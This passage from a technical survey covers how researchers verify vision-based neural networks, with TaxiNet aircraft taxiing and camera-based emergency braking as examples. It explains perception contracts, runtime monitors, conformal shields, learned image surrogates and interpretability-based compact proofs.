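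In the explanation for a handwritten 2, the fixed pixels include black background where a white stroke would turn the digit into a 0 or a 3. For TaxiNet, they follow the painted lines but also include an area of bare tarmac at the bottom of the picture, probably because the absence of a centre line there affects the network's output. An engineer could use this to decide where to put a shadow or a patch of dirt in the next test. But the explanations shrink as ε decreases, and for one image of a 0 the explanation was empty at 1 per cent. The explanations also don't show what the network computes from the fixed pixels.

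### Specifications in words

In the concept language mentioned earlier, Mangal and colleagues wrote specifications such as "if the network answers 'truck', the image shows wheels more strongly than wings". To make this precise, they split a ResNet18 classifier into two parts. The encoder, which contains nearly all the layers, turns the image into a list w of 512 numbers, and the last layer turns w into scores for ten classes.

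The meaning of "wheels" comes from CLIP, which represents pictures and sentences as lists of 512 numbers and gives similar lists to a picture and a fitting caption. Mangal and colleagues average CLIP's lists for several captions that mention wheels and call the result q_wheels. They also fit a linear translation from the classifier's numbers to CLIP's, z = Mw + d. The specification then says that for every w in a chosen region,

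if "truck" has the highest score, then z · q_wheels > z · q_wings

where each q is scaled to length 1. Everything in this statement is linear in w, so a standard solver needs only seconds to prove it or to find the largest violation.

The proof is quick because it leaves out the encoder, and an engineer who relies on it has to trust several things that nobody has proved:

- CLIP's idea of wheels has to match the human one. On test photographs of trucks, the expected comparisons nearly always held, except those that involved the concept "text".
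- The translation has to preserve what the classifier represents. It accounts for 79 per cent of the variation in CLIP's numbers. In one case CLIP recognised a plane, but after translation the classifier's numbers for the same photograph looked to CLIP like a ship.
- The region has to contain the right lists of numbers. Mangal and colleagues took the lowest and highest value of each of the 512 numbers over known photographs of a class. The resulting box includes combinations that no photograph produces, and a new photograph can fall outside it.

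Engineers can test the first two points on labelled photographs but cannot prove them. The approach can still expose faults. If the solver finds that the classifier could output "truck" for a representation in which "wing" is stronger than "wheel", a developer has a reason to look for photographs that produce such a representation.

### Using an interpretation to shorten a proof

The methods above require more computation than robustness proofs do. For each image, a robustness proof needs one query per wrong class, whereas VeriX may need hundreds of rounds of queries to explain one answer, and a circuit proof has to analyse the network and the circuit together. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network can reduce the computation a proof needs.

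*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has about 8,300 weights and a single attention step, which sets how much each of the four numbers influences the output. The aim was to prove a lower limit on accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so the bound would cover the network's whole task rather than only inputs close to one example.

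The researchers studied the weights and found that a number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and that the network then copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The researchers turned these findings into 102 proof strategies that differ in how much of the interpretation they use. The table shows four of them, with proof length measured in arithmetic operations.

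| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers alike | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also reduce attention to a simple function of a number's size | 2²¹ to 2²² | 31.6 to 67.5% |

The proof in the second row is about four million times shorter than running every input and loses less than five percentage points. It works because, in a network of this design, correct answers on certain simpler inputs guarantee a correct answer on an input with four different numbers. Using more of the interpretation makes a proof shorter but its limit weaker, because the interpretation is only approximately true and the proof must cover the worst case for whatever the interpretation leaves out. Among proofs of similar length, the limit was tighter for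 the networks that the interpretation described more accurately.

The main obstacle was small errors with no recognisable pattern. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of several matrices in turn, the errors mostly cancelled in the real network. Nobody could explain why briefly enough for a proof, so they had to assume that the errors all added up in the worst way, which made the guaranteed accuracy worthless. In the earlier weighted sum of pixel values, the worst case was also far larger than the typical case, and a deep network has many more places where such errors can build up.

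*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading any mechanistic explanation, since an accurate explanation should give a tight bound and a simple one should give a short proof. It cites two follow-up studies, but nobody seems to have produced a compact proof for a network that processes photographs. A task on lists of four numbers has a known, finite set of inputs and a correct answer for each, while a task on street scenes has neither.

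*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proved bounds, one layer at a time, on how far sparse autoencoders and similar stand-ins deviate from the language model. The gaps were substantial, and verifiers cannot yet cover a whole model.

So far, interpretability has clearly reduced the computation needed for verification only in transformers with thousands of weights. Judging by layer sizes, the largest network with provably faithful circuits has about 273,000 weights. InceptionV1 has 6.8 million, and verifiers that use no interpretation have proved properties of VGG-16, which has 138 million, for small changes to an image. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst-case treatment of unexplained errors with estimates of their typical size. That might extend the method to larger networks, but it would produce an estimate rather than a proof.

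## Aircraft taxiing by camera: proofs that assume a limit on the network's errors

The braking proof worked only if the network's distance estimate was never wrong by more than 3 m. Several research groups have studied how to find such a limit and how far to trust it. They used TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a runway or taxiway.

A camera on the right wing faces forward. From each image, a 24-layer network estimates how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the line and its heading error, the angle between the aircraft's heading and the line. A hand-written control law turns these two estimates into a steering command, so one wrong estimate affects every later image.

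Boeing's main requirement in an early study was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the taxiway centerline. Later work used looser limits, requiring the aircraft to stay within 8 m of the centerline, the distance to the taxiway's edge, and to point no more than 35 degrees away from the centerline's direction.

### Searching for failures in a flight simulator

Falsification means running a system in simulation to find a case that violates its specification. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) does this for TaxiNet with two tools. Scenic is a programming language for describing scenes, including what may vary and how likely each value is. The *VERIFAI* toolkit picks scenes from a Scenic program, runs them in a simulator and scores each run. The score is positive if the run meets the specification and negative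 if it doesn't, so a search algorithm can move towards scenes with lower scores.

The Scenic program for TaxiNet varied the time of day, clouds, rain, and the aircraft's starting position and angle. The aircraft started up to 8 m from the line and up to 30 degrees off course. It had to come within 1.5 m of the line in ten seconds and stay there until the 30-second run ended.

Random sampling was enough to find failures. In more than 4,000 runs, the aircraft met the specification 55.2 per cent of the time and left the runway 9.1 per cent of the time. It consistently did badly in the dim light of early morning. About 1,450 m along the runway, where another runway crosses and interrupts the markings, it veered off completely.

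The results fluctuated on clear afternoons. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. They also replayed failed runs using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. Every run then met the specification, so the steering law was adequate and the network had caused the failures.

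They retrained the network on new simulated images, keeping the size of the training set the same:

| Version | Met the specification | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with more scenes near the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version rarely left the runway at the crossing but still strayed several metres from the line, and elsewhere it did worse than the other retrained versions. Adding pictures of the crossing to an existing training set lowered the success rate from 82 to 73 per cent. Fremont and colleagues call a 14 per cent failure rate "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet is a prototype that nobody intends to deploy.

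If a later version had stayed on the runway in all of 4,000 random runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3/4,000, or about one run in 1,300, at 95 per cent confidence. That limit would apply only to scenes drawn from the same Scenic program, which doesn't include snow, a dirty lens or other airports. A search that steers towards failures and finds none doesn't give a failure rate, because it doesn't sample at random.

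### From a confusion matrix to a probability

Because the camera and the network are hard to model, *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2023) replaces both with a table of how often the network is wrong.

The table is a confusion matrix, which counts how often the network gives each answer for each true state. Păsăreanu's team divided the heading into three ranges and ran the network on 11,108 labelled images:

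| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A second matrix covers the position. The percentages become the probabilities of a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state.

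A simpler chain shows the calculation. Suppose the aircraft is either on the line or near the edge. On the line, the network wrongly reports an offset in 5 per cent of images, and the "correction" takes the aircraft to the edge. At the edge, the network is right in 90 per cent of images, and the aircraft returns to the line. In the other 10 per cent it reports "on the line", and the aircraft continues straight off the taxiway. If c and e are the probabilities of being on the line and at the edge, each step changes them as follows:

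new c = 0.95c + 0.9e

new e = 0.05c

and the probability of having left the taxiway grows by 0.1e. An aircraft that starts on the line has left with a probability of 0.5 per cent after two steps, 1.4 per cent after four and 38 per cent after 100.

For the full model, the researchers used PRISM, a program that calculates such probabilities for chains with many states. The length of the journey matters here too, but the team considered a short journey sufficient because TaxiNet steers only from one waypoint to the next. The probabilities appear only in charts, where the confidence intervals for a four-step journey stay below about 4 per cent for leaving the taxiway and 6 per cent for turning too far. These intervals allow for the limited number of images. Calculating them for more than four steps took over two hours, whereas PRISM calculated a single probability over 30 steps in less than a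 tenth of a second.

The intervals leave out some of the uncertainty because they give zero probability to any error that never occurred in the data, such as mistaking a left heading for a right one. Even with no such error in 2,101 images, the true rate could be about 0.14 per cent.

The model also assumes that errors in successive images are independent, but a shadow that misleads the network in one image will probably still be there in the next. In the two-state example, if the same shadow caused the error on the line and then the error at the edge, the chance of leaving within two steps would be close to 5 per cent rather than 0.5 per cent. The paper calls the result an "average-case" analysis, which is fair if the errors are as independent as the model assumes.

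### The weakest assumption on the network

One can calculate which network errors the rest of the system tolerates, instead of measuring the errors the network makes. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) allow the network to produce any output and then work out which outputs they have to exclude.

The smallest model has three positions (left, centre and right, with boundaries 2.7 m from the line) and three headings (left, straight and right, with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees). The steering law has three commands. A left turn moves an aircraft that is heading straight one position to the left and leaves it heading left, but it only straightens an aircraft that is heading right. The model counts it as an error if the aircraft moves beyond the left or right position, or if it turns left when already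 heading left or right when already heading right.

An algorithm works backwards from the errors and rules out the estimates that lead to them. The result depends only on the command that an estimate triggers:

| True position | True heading | Commands that avoid an error |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | Straight | any |
| Centre | Left | straight, right |
| Centre | Right | straight, left |
| Left | Straight | straight, right |
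| Right | Straight | straight, left |
| Left | Left | right |
| Right | Right | left |

(The aircraft starts in the centre, heading straight, and can't reach the other two combinations.)

In the last row, the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 m to the right of the line and still heading right. Three of the nine possible estimates trigger a left turn: "right, heading right", "right, heading straight" and "centre, heading right". The network is therefore allowed to estimate that an aircraft 7 m from the line is on it, provided that it estimates the heading correctly. This would count as a serious error in an accuracy score, whereas a small error may be dangerous if it changes the command.

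The algorithm produces the weakest assumption, meaning that the modelled aircraft stays safe if and only if the network satisfies it. The method remains practical on a finer grid of 101 positions, where the assumption has 301 states and takes 82 seconds to compute.

Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption, for the same reasons that apply to any camera and network. They instead propose using the rows of the table as requirements for testing and training. Their industrial partner already uses the rows to help decide what to require of the network.

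### Perception contracts

A perception contract does the same job for quantities that vary continuously. Let e be the aircraft's true distance from the line, positive to the right, and ê the network's estimate. Suppose that between two images the steering law moves the aircraft back by half the estimated distance:

new e = e − ê/2

The aircraft stays within 1.5 m of the line if e − ê/2 lies between −1.5 and 1.5, which is the same as

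2e − 3 ≤ ê ≤ 2e + 3

This is a perception contract. If the aircraft starts within 1.5 m of the line and the contract holds for every image, the aircraft stays within 1.5 m at every step. When the aircraft is on the line, the estimate may be wrong by up to 3 m in either direction. When the aircraft is 1.5 m to the right, the estimate may be up to 4.5 m too high but only 1.5 m too low, because an estimate that is too low leaves the aircraft near the edge. A single limit for all positions, like the 3 m limit in the braking example, would have to be 1.5 m.

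A contract is useful only if the network meets it. Mitra and colleagues therefore separate correctness, the proof that the system is safe under the contract, from conformance, the match between the contract and the network's measured estimates. Some methods handle both together by considering only contracts for which the safety proof succeeds and choosing the one that fits the data best. The contract can be a formula, a decision tree or a small neural network. Researchers have applied the approach to lane keeping, in simulated cars and agricultural robots, and to formation flight and automated landing.

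For landing, they also used contracts to find safe lighting conditions. The search starts with a wide range of ambient light and sun angles and fits a contract to the network's estimates under all of them. If the safety proof fails, the search repeats with a narrower range that still includes at least one condition in which the system is known to work. The final range is part of an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. This result is practical because a pilot can check the sun's angle before landing but can't check the network's error.

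### What labelled images can establish

As with the 3 m bound, a network verifier can't confirm any of these statements about the network's errors. The evidence has to come from images where the aircraft's true position is known, either because a simulator produced them or because the aircraft carried extra instruments.

Such evidence can limit the estimated failure rate of a contract, but it can't rule out failure. If all 11,108 TaxiNet images satisfied a contract, the true violation rate could still be as high as about one image in 3,700, at 95 per cent confidence. This bound assumes that future images come from the same source. That assumption is a concern for TaxiNet because the original version did well in the late morning and badly a few hours earlier. A contract fitted to late-morning images would have looked sound despite the poor performance earlier in the day.

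In a few special cases, researchers can derive the error limit from geometry. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) do this in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* for flat objects of known shape, such as traffic signs and runway markings. From the shape and the camera's properties, they calculate the image each camera position should produce, and they use these calculations to train an estimator with a guaranteed error limit. The guarantee requires that the whole object is visible and that the real black-and-white image differs from the calculated one by no more than a fixed amount. Worn paint or a shadow across the marking could break the second condition. Another approach, explained in the next section, trains a generative model to produce the images the taxiway camera would record.

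### Checking the error model in a new environment

A system's error model may no longer apply when the system moves to new conditions. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* proposes a way to measure whether the model still applies.

The method replaces every probability in the Markov model with a range. For example, the network misclassified 2,139 of the 7,035 straight headings as "left", which gives a range of roughly 29.3 to 31.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The safety calculation uses the worst combination of values within the ranges. Before the system enters a new environment, engineers collect labelled data there and calculate the probability that the new error rates lie within the old ranges. The method gives both the probability that the system is safe if the model holds and the probability that the model holds.

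The main test used a simulated agent with no camera, which walks to a target and estimates the target's position with random errors. In four data sets from the original environment, the confidence that the model still applied was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments where the estimates were shifted by 2.45 units or more, the confidence was always 0, and the agent's success rate fell from 100 per cent to between 2.5 and 50.5 per cent.

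The separation is perfect, but every shift was larger than the 2 units by which the agent can miss the target and still succeed. The researchers left out smaller shifts because they could not be sure whether those environments fell outside the model, and such gradual changes are probably the ones an operator would overlook. The reported confidence is also a median over all the states in the model, so the error rates could be wrong in almost half of the states without lowering the median much.

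The guaranteed success rate can also be far below the actual one. In the original environment the agent always succeeded, but the model's guarantee was only 58 per cent. The guarantee also depends heavily on the size of the grid squares. In a separate comparison, halving the side of each square raised it from 3.6 to 99.98 per cent.

### Monitors that never learn the true position

If nobody can prove in advance that the network meets an assumption, a program on board could check the assumption during operation and raise an alarm when it is violated. The aircraft carries the network because it has no other measurement of its true position, so the program can't directly check whether each estimate falls within the range permitted for that position. If the network estimates that the aircraft is on the line while it is steadily 2 m to the right, the output is the same as that of a correct network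 on a centred aircraft.

Păsăreanu and colleagues get around this by computing a second assumption that refers only to the sequence of estimates. With three positions, the resulting monitor has seven states, the same number as the rows in the table of safe commands. The numbers match because, in the model, the aircraft starts at a known place and each command has a fixed effect, so the past estimates determine the past commands, and these determine where the aircraft is. The monitor in effect uses dead reckoning, which means working out a position from speed and course.

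PRISM confirmed that the modelled aircraft never violates the safety limits with this monitor in place. But a gust of wind or a wet surface can make a real aircraft turn less than the model predicts, and from then on the monitor's calculated position is wrong. The aircraft needs the camera because dead reckoning is not accurate enough to guarantee safety over long distances. An alarm also interrupts the journey, and the probability of an alarm approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, even with the more accurate of two versions of the network.

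Another kind of monitor checks activations inside the network. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* extracts rules that link the activations of certain units to errors of more than 1 m or 5 degrees. One rule combines eight conditions on individual units. If an image triggers a rule, the system takes another picture, and after several such images in a row it hands control to the pilot. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1 per cent passed the check. The network was more accurate on those, and the calculated probability of leaving the taxiway fell.

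This is one of the few cases in which information about a network's internal units is used directly in a safety calculation. The rules are statistical, however, and may miss kinds of error that were not in the data. The calculation also assumes that each image fails independently of the one before. On that assumption, if 17.9 per cent of images fail, three failures in a row happen only 0.6 per cent of the time, but a shadow that triggers the rule in one image will probably trigger it in the next.

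A perception contract can also be used in reverse, to work out a range for the true value from the network's estimate. In the example above, an estimate of 1 m means the true distance lies between −1 and 2 m, and a controller could choose a command that is safe for that whole range. Mitra and colleagues report that researchers have used this idea to help a system recover during operation. It works only while the contract holds, and a failure of the contract cannot be detected from the estimate alone.

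### Allowing only commands that are safe for every likely position

Conformal prediction also gives a set of possible states. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines it with a shield, a filter that sits between the controller and the vehicle and permits only commands that are safe enough for every state in the set.

In the table of safe commands, "centre, heading left" permits straight and right, while "centre, heading right" permits straight and left. If the set contains both states, the shield permits only straight. If the set contains "left, heading left" and "right, heading right", no command is safe for both, so the vehicle has to stop, take another picture or call for help.

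Scarbro's team tested the shield on a small wheeled robot on a simulated taxiway, with five positions and three headings. They collected 5,500 images and used 15 per cent for calibration. The robot's commands sometimes failed at random, as they might in wind. The shield permitted a command only if the risk of failure within the next few steps was at most 10, 20 or 30 per cent, assuming the best possible commands afterwards. For comparison, they also ran the robot with a shield that treated a single estimate as correct.

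The robot completed more journeys with sets that contain the true state 95 per cent of the time than with the comparison shield. Raising that figure to 99 or 99.5 per cent reduced failures further, but made the sets so large that the robot often got stuck and completed fewer journeys than with the comparison shield.

Scarbro and colleagues proved a limit on the risk over a whole journey, but only for a robot that always knows its true state and never gets stuck. If each command may carry a risk of up to λ, the probability of failure within n steps is at most

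1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

For λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, the bound on the probability of failure is 96 per cent, so the proof permits a robot that nearly always fails. For a robot with a camera, the paper leaves even the guarantee for a single command to future work. The conformal guarantee requires calibration images that resemble those the robot will take, but the shield changes where the robot goes and so which images it takes. The paper suggests driving with the shield on, collecting new images, recalibrating and repeating, but does not test whether this leads to a guarantee.

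## Emergency braking by camera: proofs that replace the camera with a model

A perception contract leaves the images out of the proof. Another approach keeps the network in the proof and replaces the camera with a perception surrogate, a function that takes the true state and produces the picture a camera would record there. If g is the surrogate and f the perception network, the verifier analyses the combined function

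f(g(s, z))

Here s is the state, such as the distance to an obstacle, and z is a few numbers describing what can vary while the state stays the same, such as the light. The combined function takes these few inputs instead of thousands of pixel values, and an engineer can write down a range for each. The property "if the obstacle is 40 to 41 m away, the estimate is at most 44 m" then becomes a statement about a few input ranges, like the ACAS Xu properties, and bound propagation can treat the surrogate's layers like any others.

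Such a proof covers every picture that g can produce, so g has to be simple enough to bound and realistic enough for the result to matter.

### Cameras as geometry

For simple scenes, g follows from geometry. In a pinhole camera, all light passes through a single point. If the camera is level, a point on the ground at distance d appears below the horizon by

y = F·h/d

where h is the camera's height and F its focal length in pixels. With h = 1.5 m and F = 500, the base of an obstacle 40 m away appears 18.8 pixels below the horizon. At 43 m it appears 17.4 pixels below, so the 3 m error in the braking example corresponds to little more than one pixel.

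*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) encodes this kind of geometry as neural network layers and places them in front of a network that lands an aircraft, so that existing verifiers can analyse both as one network. The camera model describes one runway, and Mitra and colleagues point out that a different environment requires a new model.

A more general method in their survey describes a scene as a collection of triangles. It divides the camera's possible positions into regions where every position gives the same image, then runs the network once per region. The number of regions can be enormous, and the largest scenes, with up to 800 triangle edges, took about an hour. A later version that groups similar images scales much better. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) handles richer scenes made of Gaussian splats, which are soft-edged coloured blobs that software fits to pictures of a place.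 It computes a lowest and highest value for every pixel over a range of camera positions and angles. Its test scenes include a pine tree and a large airport.

All these methods need a complete description of the scene. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) states that no established method models the range of images a system may encounter in the real world.

### A learned camera for taxiing

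Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained the surrogate from examples instead. (Sydney Katz, the first author, is not the Katz of Reluplex.) They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

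They applied this to a small version of TaxiNet that reads greyscale pictures of 8 by 16 pixels. Their generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two latent variables, which are numbers without an assigned meaning that account for other differences, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Joining the generator to the network reduces the number of inputs from 128 to four.

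The proof uses reachability analysis, which computes the set of states that a system can reach. Katz and colleagues divided the aircraft's positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they used a verifier to find the lowest and highest steering command over all states in the cell and all values of the latent variables. They then used the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft might occupy next. Finally, they worked backwards from the cells beyond the runway's edge and marked every cell from which the aircraft might leave the runway, so the unmarked cells are safe.

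They proved that an aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere on it with a reasonably small heading error. If the error is at most 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there.

The 10,000 training pictures came from a flight simulator and showed a 200 m stretch of one runway. The result therefore does not cover a runway crossing like the one that led another version of TaxiNet off course. A generator can also miss part of its training data. Katz and colleagues rejected one that seemed to produce only views between two dashes of the centre line, because a proof based on it would have left out the other views. To detect such gaps, they used a verifier to find the generated picture closest to each training picture. This check can't reveal conditions missing from the training pictures.

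### From taxiing to braking

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, took the method to a simulated car that approaches a stationary vehicle. A network estimates the distance from a picture of 32 by 32 pixels. A second network turns this estimate and the true speed into a braking command u between 0 and 1. Every 0.05 seconds, the distance d and speed v change as follows:

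new d = d − 0.05v

new v = v − 0.05(2.53 + 5.40u)

The car must stop before the distance d reaches zero. Cai and colleagues divided distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. Their GAN takes the distance and four latent variables as input.

The earlier method overestimates the range of states the system can reach, partly because it bounds the command separately from the state. For example, under the steering law from the previous section, new e = e − ê/2, an aircraft that starts between 0 and 1 m from the line and has a perfect estimate ends up between 0 and 0.5 m from it. A verifier that first bounds the correction (0 to 0.5 m) and then subtracts it from the range for e gets −0.5 to 1 m. Cai and colleagues avoid this by adding the equations of motion to the network as a final layer, so that the verifier bounds the new state directly.

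Rounding to cells causes a larger error. A car 60 m from the obstacle and rolling at less than 0.3 m/s moves at most 1.5 cm in one step. If it starts at the edge of its cell nearest the obstacle, it enters the next cell, and the analysis then has to assume that it could be anywhere in that cell, including at the edge nearest the obstacle. One step later it may be in the cell after that. Rounding also discards the braking, so the speed stays in the lowest band in the analysis. After 100 steps, or five seconds, the analysis can no longer rule out a collision. Analysing one step at a time proved none of the 10,000 cells safe.

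Cai and colleagues therefore unrolled the loop by joining two or three copies of the generator, the controller and the equations of motion into one network, and they rounded only at the end. They proved 384 cells safe with two copies and 2,669 with three. Simulations found collisions from 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. Networks with more than three copies were too large for the verifier.

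A controller that issues commands less often is easier to verify, because the car moves further between roundings. When the network issued 10 commands per second instead of 20, the undecided share fell from 38.7 to 7.4 per cent, and with 5 commands it fell to 3.5 per cent. But the lower rates also made the car slightly more dangerous, as the number of cells with collisions rose to 3,521 with 10 commands per second and 3,617 with 5.

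### An image model with a physical input

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) object that a GAN's latent variables have no physical meaning. If a proof holds for all values between −0.01 and 0.01, an engineer can't tell from that range which weather it covers. For the colour version of the braking problem, they built an image model with a single latent variable, the sun's altitude, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees.

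The model expands the state into a coarse 4 by 4 grid of values and doubles the resolution three times. The sun's altitude z enters only near the end, where it rescales and shifts each channel of the picture:

new h = (1 + γ(z))·h + β(z)

Here h is a value in the channel, and γ and β are linear functions of z. Both are zero when training starts, so the model's pictures at first depend only on the state. The state therefore mainly determines the geometry, and the sun determines the brightness and colours.

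Akinwande and colleagues used only operations that verifiers can bound. The least convenient is the product γ(z)·h. If γ is at least γ₀ and h at least h₀, then (γ − γ₀)(h − h₀) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives a linear lower limit:

γh ≥ γ₀h + h₀γ − γ₀h₀

The other combinations of lowest and highest values give the remaining limits.

The team recorded 13,056 training frames in CARLA, a driving simulator, over 240 approaches to the obstacle. The model has 28,591 parameters and trains in about 30 seconds. On held-out frames, its typical pixel error was 0.118 of the brightness range, compared with 0.191 for Cai's colour GAN, which has 3.86 million parameters. The comparison somewhat favours the new model, which received the sun's true altitude for each frame, while the GAN's latent variables stayed at their middle values.

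### From a search for crashes to backward bounds

Akinwande and colleagues also developed a new verification procedure, which runs the cheapest analyses first.

It first looks for failures by simulating 5,000 random starts per cell, with random latent values, and recalculates any collision in higher precision. One confirmed collision falsifies the whole cell, even if other starts in it are safe.

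For each remaining cell, the procedure works forward in time, at each step bounding the pictures, then the commands and then the next states. It proves a cell safe if the upper bound on the speed reaches zero while the lower bound on the distance is still positive. The analysis covers 11.9 seconds, which is long enough for the car to stop from any starting speed, since it starts at no more than 30 m/s and slows by at least 2.53 m/s each second.

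If the bounds are too loose, the procedure adjusts the slopes of the linear bounds and divides the cell into 4, 16 or 36 smaller cells. For parts that are still undecided, it unrolls several steps into one network, as Cai and colleagues did.

The last stage works backwards from a collision. It computes a set that contains every state at an intermediate step from which the car could still crash in the remaining time. If this set does not overlap the forward bounds at that step, the cell is safe. Forward bounds get looser with every step, so this check can prove a cell safe when a forward calculation over the whole period cannot.

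| | Greyscale, Cai's GAN | Colour, new image model |
|---|---|---|
| Proved by forward bounds | 2,208 | 305 |
| Proved after refinement | 551 | 156 |
| Proved by unrolling | 3 | 0 |
| Proved by backward bounds | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Proved in total | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Falsified | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Undecided | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 1,043 | 550 |

The procedure decided every cell of the greyscale problem, including the 3,868 that Cai and colleagues had left open. Those cells took about 1,030 of the 1,043 hours. Because this result uses Cai's GAN unchanged, the improvement comes from the new procedure and not from the new image model. In colour, the procedure has decided more than 80 per cent of the cells and has not yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided ones. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the whole colour problem would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. They do not know why unrolling contributes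 so little.

Most of the falsified cells are unsafe because of the limits of the brakes. With full braking, the car slows by 7.93 m/s each second and needs about 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. A rough calculation from the equations of motion suggests that about 3,300 of the 10,000 cells contain a starting state from which even immediate full braking would fail. Better perception or a better braking rule could therefore make only about 150 more cells safe.

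Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that the bounds account for rounding errors in the software that computes them. The proofs also cover very small images; a 640 by 480 pixel picture has 300 times as many values as each of these.

### The cost of attention

Cai's colour controller uses attention, as transformers do. Verifiers have no efficient way to bound this step, so Akinwande and colleagues replaced the controller's perception network with a convolutional one for the colour result. They then gave three perception networks the same budget of 10 GPU-hours:

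| Perception network | Parameters | Cells proved | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Original size, with attention | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.17 m |

The most accurate of the three is also the hardest to verify. The surrogate adds to the difficulty: the problem didn't fit into the memory of an H100 graphics processor with Cai's colour GAN in front. Cai and colleagues had proved 5,707 cells safe for a controller with attention at 10 commands per second. The proofs took about 3,600 hours.

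### One picture for each state

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, removed the latent variables. Their deterministic model produces exactly one greyscale picture of 96 by 96 pixels for each state. They argue that latent variables make a verifier check many pictures that the camera would never record.

Geng and colleagues train their image model to reduce pixel errors mainly where they matter to the controller. They found those places by covering one patch of a picture at a time and measuring how much the command changed. The training also penalises any difference between the commands for the real and the generated picture. When the team gave this penalty a very large weight, the commands hardly improved, but the squared pixel error on the braking task nearly tripled. They observe that the model then fits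 the controller rather than the camera. A retrained controller would probably need a new image model, whereas Akinwande's team trained their model on the images alone, without the controller.

Geng and colleagues compared the model with a GAN on their own braking task, using ten small boxes of starting states. The computed limits on the car's safety margin were 0.48 m apart on average with the model and 1.83 m apart with the GAN. The model's limits were closer together partly because it has only one picture per state, so the proof covers only a street where the light never changes. The model reproduced the car's motion only slightly better than the GAN. Its runs differed from those with simulator frames by 4.45 per cent of the state range, compared with 5.26 per cent for the GAN.

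### No theorem connects the model to the camera

Akinwande and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for the system with the surrogate, and that no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces. They also measured the surrogate's accuracy against frames from a simulator. Estornell and colleagues add that the sets a verifier computes from a learned image model may not contain everything the real system can do.

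One could try to close the gap by proving that the network's answer is stable around each generated picture, and Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with noise. But the typical pixel error of 0.118 is about 30 of the 255 brightness steps, while the robustness proofs for small classifiers covered changes of 2 to 8 steps.

The braking proof carries over to the real car if the car moves as the equations predict and, for every real picture, the network's estimate lies within the range that it gives for generated pictures at the same distance. The generated pictures therefore don't need to be accurate pixel by pixel. The condition on the estimates is a perception contract, so engineers can test it but not prove it. A car that takes five seconds to stop uses 100 pictures. Even if the contract fails for only one picture in 1,000, the chance of at least one violation during the stop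 is almost 10 per cent if violations are independent. After a violation, the proof no longer rules out a crash, although a crash would not necessarily follow.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to base the safety of AI systems in general on proofs of this kind. They call for three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
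- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least limits the probability that it does not

In the braking case, the world model consists of the image model and the equations of motion, and the specification is that the car stops before the distance reaches zero.

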